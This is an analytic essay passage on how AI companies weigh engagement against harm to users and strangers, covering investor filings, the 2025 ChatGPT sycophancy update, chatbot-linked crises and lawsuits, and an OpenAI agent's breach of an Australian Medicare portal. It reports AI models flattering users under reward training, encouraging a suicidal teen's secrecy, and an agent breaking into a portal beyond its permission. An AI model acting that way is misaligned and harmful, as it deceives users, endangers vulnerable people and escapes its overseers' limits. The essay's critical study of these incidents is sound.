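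Developers may not be solely responsible for this division of labour. If the foundations that pay for outside testing care most about catastrophe, evaluators will specialise in it whatever the companies want. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that companies pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for their own independence, which cover access to models, pay that depends on certain conditions, and withdrawal from an evaluation when there is a conflict of interest. A common fund would make evaluators more independent, but somebody would still have to decide how much of it to spend on research on bias or fraud.

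### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose risks that could matter to investors, and they can face legal liability if the disclosures are misleading. These disclosures give some idea of which harms companies expect to pay for, though they are not written for model releases.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with company filings from before and after each one, and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as security holes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

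In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about that type of harm before the incident and did so again afterwards. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of harm before or after.

The omission was not necessarily improper, since the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, not risks to other people, such as Turkish journalists. For the same reason, the filings suggest that these companies expected harms to society to cost them very little, as the economic models predict for diffuse harm.

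The evidence is limited because the sample includes companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it, and many of the warnings are general enough to cover almost anything. The results also depend on how finely the researchers divide the risks. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 50% of the incidents when the risks were divided into 24 types, and for 42% when they were divided into seven broader types.

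Companies rarely changed what they told investors after an incident. In about 5% of cases, the company first disclosed that type of risk after the incident, and in about 1% it revised its warning to reflect what had happened.

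## Inside accounts of product and publication decisions

Release documents and investor filings rarely show what a company's managers knew when they made a decision, or which objections they overruled. Outsiders depend for this information on employees who talk to journalists, leaked documents and occasionally a company's own account of a mistake. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, because OpenAI published an explanation that outsiders can compare with what its staff told reporters.

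### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One of them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

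OpenAI trains its updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy.

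An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 6.9 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery even though nobody at the company chose to reward it.

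According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences, so the thumbs ratings were not the only source of the problem. Other companies' chatbots flatter people too, and Fortune (2025) cites a Stanford paper that treats sycophancy as a form of misalignment. The decision to release the update is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the training, which reveals little about them.

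### The warning and the release

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. According to four employees, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

This test was a poor check on the training because both rewarded whatever users liked. If flattery made someone dependent on ChatGPT over several weeks, their daily visits would count in the model's favour.

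OpenAI also had a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tested each new version by hand. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

OpenAI confirms the main facts. It says it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and that this decision was "the wrong call". But it also says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because overruling vague unease is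 less serious than overruling a warning about a known danger.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have settled the argument, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked whether its most advanced models could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company therefore had a formal process for catastrophic risks before it had one for a fault that affected its customers every day, which counts against the rival claim, at least for OpenAI in 2025.

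OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. Users immediately began to mock it. One asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to make it flatter users less, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good.

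But the previous version, which staff called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further than GG because it didn't want to lose the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This may be stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the original launch, because the danger was clear by then.

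### Users in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulation, and persuaded a Toronto recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and explained how to tie a noose.

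HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these crises. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT. Some users credit GPT-4o with helping them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were because it wasn't looking for them. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material showing child sexual abuse. This complicates the claim that developers neglect harm to others, because OpenAI missed harm to its own users while monitoring for fraud and influence operations, which mostly harm people other than the user running them.

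In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table applies its percentages to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The last two columns give OpenAI's estimates of how much an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, reduced bad answers. One compares the updated model with the August version of GPT-5 in everyday use, and the other gives clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

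| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Fewer bad answers than August's GPT-5 | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since any group of 800 million includes many people in distress. Some users also appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms and that small changes in method could alter the figures substantially. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

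OpenAI wrote its definition of a bad answer with help from clinicians, and clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But outside testing also found improvement. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory tested GPT-5 with the non-profit Common Sense Media, said it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

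Most of the people harmed were ChatGPT's own users, though Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) mentions a lawsuit over a woman whose son killed her after a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT. The company should have more commercial reason to protect users than strangers, because users can complain or leave. Users' complaints got HH removed within days, but those complaints were about flattery that was irritating and silly. People who believed the flattery often came back for hours a day, so the harm to them looked like success in the company's figures. The market protected them little better than it protects strangers, as the economic models predict for harm that users don't notice.

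### A safer model that people used less

OpenAI had begun work on safer responses before Raine's parents sued in August 2025. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation about protecting vulnerable users. GPT-5, released in August, was less likely to agree with people's delusions. In September OpenAI announced stronger protections for teenagers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began to send conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks, which would be unusual for a company that cared only about how long people used its product.

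Many users disliked the new model because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o entirely but soon gave paying subscribers access to it again.

It is uncertain how much the safety changes reduced ChatGPT use. OpenAI's chief financial officer told investors that time spent on ChatGPT had fallen slightly after restrictions on content in early August, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), a second-hand summary of a leaked call. Outside estimates in Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* show a much bigger drop, from 28 minutes a day per American user on 30 July to 20.5 in late October. But Apptopia dates the slowdown to mid-September, when Google's and Meta's new image and video tools were attracting attention, so competition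 may explain more of the drop than the safety changes do.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Users could also choose a friendlier personality.

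The sequence of events shows that managers saw in their usage figures that safety changes had reduced use, and quickly tried to recover it. A growth target doesn't show that a company has abandoned safety, and OpenAI published the improvements in the table the same month it set the target. In December Altman raised the alert to "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, explain that these signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who worked on the model told them that the earlier shift to this feedback had given daily use a "wow" bump. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst effects.

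Platformer concludes that arguments for growth and engagement increasingly prevailed inside OpenAI. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 because the company was introducing advertising to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and would not let them influence answers, but Hitzig feared that the need for revenue would lead it to gradually weaken these promises. Because this was a prediction, it is weaker evidence than the HH launch, but she made it publicly under her own name.

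ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026) reported that Altman told staff in February that it was again growing by more than 10% a month. If the safety changes slowed growth, they did not do so for long. Managers who judge a safeguard by its first few months of usage figures may therefore overestimate how much it reduces growth.

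### Research on lost jobs

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, which may affect people who have never used ChatGPT. According to Futurism, WIRED's four sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration.

One of the two was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and joined the evaluator METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Other insiders said OpenAI preferred to publicise good news, such as a finding that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

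OpenAI's reporting structure makes the complaint plausible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, chief economist Aaron Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. An economist who reports to the executive in charge of the company's reputation may learn which results are welcome without being told to suppress any.

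OpenAI denied the accusation and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world it was also "expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should work on solutions before it publicises a problem, but it could also justify holding back almost any unwelcome finding, because the company can always say it is still working on a solution.

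Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked. A draft with managers' comments would be much better evidence than a farewell message, because researchers may also leave over ordinary disagreements about quality or priorities. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, had also complained about limits on publication. He attributed them to the company's high profile, which led people to examine everything it published from many angles. Such scrutiny would discourage controversial research on any subject, including catastrophic risk.

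In April 2026 OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of threats to employment. It divides American jobs into four groups, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). The first, with 18% of jobs, faces the highest near-term risk of automation and includes bookkeepers and customer service staff. Another 24% could shrink, although people would still lead the work, 12% could grow, and 46% face the least immediate change. OpenAI probably would not have published the first two figures, which together cover 42% of jobs, if it were determined to hide the subject.

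However, the study also emphasised reassuring results. Unemployment had risen less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, and workers were using AI for less than a quarter of what it could theoretically do in the most exposed jobs. Both results may be correct, but they don't settle the dispute, because Cunningham's complaint was about what OpenAI chose not to publish, and the study appeared after WIRED's report had made it embarrassing to stay silent.

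Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, has repeatedly and publicly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of fearmongering to gain favourable regulation. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and sells similar products, so a commercial interest in selling AI can't by itself explain OpenAI's caution.

### Meta's rules for children and xAI's search for users

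In 2025, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which the company admits are genuine. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They gave "every inch of you is a masterpiece" as an example of an acceptable reply to a shirtless eight-year-old, but forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

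Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the document. A spokesman said the examples were mistakes that contradicted company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Several departments would all have had to miss these examples, though people sometimes approve a 200-page document without reading every one. Meta did not revise some other passages that Reuters had raised. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family as long as it said the story was untrue.

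The rules show what Meta permitted but not why. They contain careful instructions for refusing to make a topless picture of Taylor Swift, including the option of offering a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead, so their writers had considered harm to at least some people outside the conversation. Meta may have wanted to keep children engaged, which would fit the passages about romance, but Reuters did not report a memo or usage target that would confirm this.

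Former xAI employees do describe such a target. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for The Washington Post, that in meeting after meeting during 2025, Elon Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spent talking to Grok. The company asked staff to sign a waiver saying they might have to work with disturbing sexual material. It also released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion instructed to be possessive of the user and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

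xAI's image tools harmed third parties, whereas Ani mainly put users at risk. Two people told the Post that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, a person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views. xAI nevertheless built its editing tools into X in December, shortly before the flood of sexualised pictures.

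Of the inside accounts, this one matches the neglect claim most closely. Managers had been warned about harm to strangers, a usage target encouraged them to go ahead, and the product became more popular. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, though some of the increase may have come from publicity. Disorganisation also played a part. Safety staff at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, and for most of 2025 xAI chose to keep its own AI safety team at only two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals.

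Most of the Post's sources were anonymous, but its reporters also obtained the waiver and the companions' instructions. X and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, but Herald Business, citing a 2026 report by The Information, says that xAI's safety team had about six members in late 2025 and has since shrunk. Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornography or other adult content. If they are right, strict limits on sexual material would threaten much of Grok's traffic, which helps to explain why xAI has been slower than its rivals to impose them.

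### Decisions that favoured safety

Inside accounts can show that engagement sometimes outweighed safety, but not how often. Employees who lose an argument about safety have more reason to call a reporter than those who win one, and a cancelled launch leaves no victims to interview. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the inside accounts discuss two of them, HH and GG. Nobody outside the company knows how many other versions it rejected because they seemed harmful.

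Many of the accounts also come from people who left OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reduced their reliance on former employees by interviewing some people who were working on safety and spoke with the company's approval. OpenAI has the most popular chatbot and attracts the most reporting, so the lack of a similar investigation into Google, for example, doesn't mean that Google's managers made better choices.

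They also found an early decision that went the other way. In 2020 many people were forming attachments to companions on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed advice about eating disorders and suicide. Some colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI gave up a growing market, apparently without a lawsuit or scandal forcing it to, but it was then a much smaller business with no consumer chatbot of its own.

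OpenAI similarly dropped its plan for erotic conversations after its filters failed to reliably remove references to bestiality and incest, according to AInauten, a news digest relaying the Financial Times. The company was also moving away from risky consumer features towards business tools, so the decision may have suited its commercial strategy.

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which staff credited with large increases in daily use during 2024 and 2025. It told the public that few people still used the model. People briefed on the decision said that officials in internal meetings also described the model's potential for harm as difficult to contain. Lawyers for the victims attributed the retirement to their lawsuits, 13 of which a California judge had just combined. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, so OpenAI gave up far less use than it would have by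 withdrawing the model in April 2025.

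## What happens when companies are made to pay

If companies neglect a harm because it falls on other people, they should neglect it less once it costs them money. Since 2024, lawsuits have made some chatbot harms expensive for developers, which allows a rough test of this. A death tends to bring a lawsuit, news coverage and questions from politicians within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell which of them a company responded to. Companies can also act before anyone sues if they expect a lawsuit.

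### Chatbots and their users

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. That week the company announced a reminder after an hour's use and changes to what minors would see, which cost it little. A year later, on 29 October 2025, it took a more expensive step and announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November.

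In between, more families had sued, a federal judge had let most of Garcia's case go ahead, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had demanded information about children's safety from Character.AI and six other companies. Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions as reasons for the ban. The sequence is consistent with a company responding to rising expected costs, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the suits themselves and how much from the publicity they created.

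OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, 34 days after Adam Raine's parents sued the company on 26 August. It had started work on safer responses before the suit, so the suit may have sped up some changes without being their original cause.

The Tech Justice Law Project and another legal organisation filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, for the families of people who had died by suicide and for survivors of delusions, who said they had suffered involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations. Tech Justice Law (2026), as the group now calls itself, filed three more in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness whose lawyers say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs are recovering from psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI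 Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

| Case | Main allegation | Status | Related product change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI, from October 2024 | Chatbots drew children into dependence and self-harm | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms | First limits for minors in October 2024; no open-ended chats for them from November 2025 |
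| Raine and other private suits against OpenAI, from August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | Many coordinated in San Francisco, with new cases arriving in October 2026 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman, June 2026 | Deception, negligence and unsafe design | Returned to state court | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | False claims of safety; misuse of children's data | Recently filed in eight state courts | The teenagers' version came two months earlier |

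Companies made every change in the table without waiting for a verdict. They seem to be responding to the threat of a large bill. They respond most readily where a jury would be most sympathetic, which is why so many of the changes concern minors. Adults have also benefited, for example from the better crisis responses that OpenAI reported in October 2025, but their lawsuits have produced nothing as drastic as Character.AI's ban. Anthropic, however, has barred under-18s from its Claude chatbot without a wrongful-death suit to prompt it. The rule costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

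### Suing over the promise of safety

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. For example, they allege that it helped with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and damaged critical thinking. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

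A state that sues OpenAI for deception can usually win penalties by showing that the company misled consumers. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's wrongful-death suit. Even a diffuse harm such as weaker critical thinking can therefore count against a company, although no user would sue over it alone. But the penalty is for what the company said, so OpenAI could reduce its exposure either by making the product safer or by promising less, which is cheaper.

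OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls. By then Florida had sued the company and a group of states was investigating it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June. This is probably the clearest case of a company changing its product between one legal threat and the next, though a version for teenagers also helps to sell subscriptions to families.

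Federal pressure is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not accuse either company of anything, and there is no outcome yet.

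### What Meta paid, and when

The states suing OpenAI took their approach from litigation over social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) links their suits to the settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached two months earlier over the same kind of complaint. Meta's case shows that a harm can continue for a long time before the company responsible has to pay for it.

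Meta's researchers reported in 2019 that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and the press published their findings in 2021. According to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*, 29 states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had built features such as infinite scroll to keep children on its apps. Juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined $381 million against Meta and Google in March 2026 (TNW, 2026). Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

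JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas at more than $1 billion. Only $12 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed, which comes to about $1.7 billion a year over the seven years since the internal research, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions, according to Fortune (2026). These figures don't measure the harm, so they can't show what share of it Meta is paying for, but a manager who had foreseen the whole payment in 2019 would have had to weigh it against what Meta stood to gain from seven years of teenagers' attention.

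The settlement requires changes that Meta had not made voluntarily. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists limits on teenagers' access at night, like counts hidden by default, an option to turn off the personalised feed, and a ban on some cosmetic-surgery filters. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. An independent auditor gets access to staff and raw data, but its reports will apparently stay confidential. The settlement does not change infinite scroll. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argues that Meta avoided a drastic redesign and shifted much of the work to parents. A legal expert interviewed in Harvard's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined teenagers to get round the limits.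 In August, the agreement still needed a judge's approval.

Meta must pay about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules and make comparable payments. It would then also have to block night-time use for longer and tighten its daily limit. Within hours, Meta wrote publicly to TikTok and YouTube, urging them to join. A company that restricts its teenage users alone may lose them to a rival, so Meta's willingness to pay more if its rivals face the same rules suggests that competition accounted for much of what it stood to lose from safety measures. Liability for one company doesn't remove the risk of losing users to rivals, as in the economic models of a race.

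States sued Meta 19 years after Facebook began, but Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy". If she is right, the Meta case has already raised the amount chatbot companies expect to pay for harm to minors, and Meta's trial may have influenced some of their recent changes more than the suits against them did.

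### Victims who never used the product

A user can at least produce a transcript. Strangers face other obstacles.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home and then five students and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province's complaint relies on whistleblowers who told the Wall Street Journal that safety staff had recommended contacting police and that leaders, including Altman, overruled them. OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning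 Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

Seven victims' families sued in California, and *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported another 30 suits in September from school staff and people who were students at the time. OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Three days later, British Columbia sued for costs including a replacement school and mental health care, and asked for an order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations. The province asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026).

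Tracing is unusually easy here because the company's own records connect it to the killer. The difficulty is establishing a *duty of care*, the legal obligation to protect a particular person from harm. American law does not generally make people liable for failing to warn about someone else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. But ChatGPT is not legally a therapist, and a court would have to decide whether pupils at a school were identifiable enough.

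Liability based on what a company knew could also backfire. OpenAI is in court partly because it looked for dangerous conversations and found one. A developer that never looked would have no flagged account to explain. If companies paid for every missed threat but nothing for a mistaken report, they would report far too many people. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had triggered a report, police would have received 8,000 reports a week, most of them probably about people who would never have hurt anyone. The sensible threshold is somewhere between that and never reporting anyone, and a company that pays for neither missed threats nor mistaken reports has little reason to find it.

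In the Florida State University shooting, the complaint is about what ChatGPT told the gunman. He had more than 200 conversations with it before the attack and asked when and where the campus would be most crowded, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Florida's prosecutors are working from the theory that a person who gave the same answers would be guilty of aiding the crime. But aiding a crime normally requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a chatbot or to a company that did not know about the conversations.

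For fake sexual images, the obstacle to holding companies liable is more likely to be immunity. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It helps a platform that hosts a fake picture much more than one whose own chatbot made it. TNW reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, which would expose Grok's owner to a kind of liability that social media companies avoided for decades. But X restricted Grok in January 2026, amid public outrage and threatened or actual bans, ten months before Virginia and Oregon sued. Losing access to a country is also a penalty, and governments can impose it much faster than a court can award damages.

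### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

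Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was strictly a third party and didn't know about the breach. After an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and that Australia's acting prime minister said Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September.

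The Australian government was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. But OpenAI caused most of the delay. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation before reporting in full, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That may be true, but a company that bore the cost of an unrepaired hole in the portal would have had a reason to hurry.

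OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). No lawsuit had forced it to. Publicity and the threat of regulation are likelier causes, since the press had been reporting the breach for several days and an Australian investigation had begun.

Compensation would probably have been a weak incentive, since Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach minor. Criminal law may not fit either. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Australia now plans a regulator that can fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and is considering an offence of failing to take reasonable steps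 to prevent a model's harmful conduct. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, the legal academic Michael Duffy warns that it would still be difficult to prove fault and foreseeability. Ed Santow, another academic, expects civil penalties to matter more in practice.

The reporting rule matters more than the size of the fine. American states are already using OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing in their complaints what the company admitted about the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that these October suits cover agents as well as children, and that Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Using disclosures this way gives a company a reason not to look for problems, as with the flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge case. A duty to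 report, with a penalty for hiding what a reasonable search would find, changes that incentive. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian review recommended considering such a duty, with deadlines.

### Harms that bring no lawsuit

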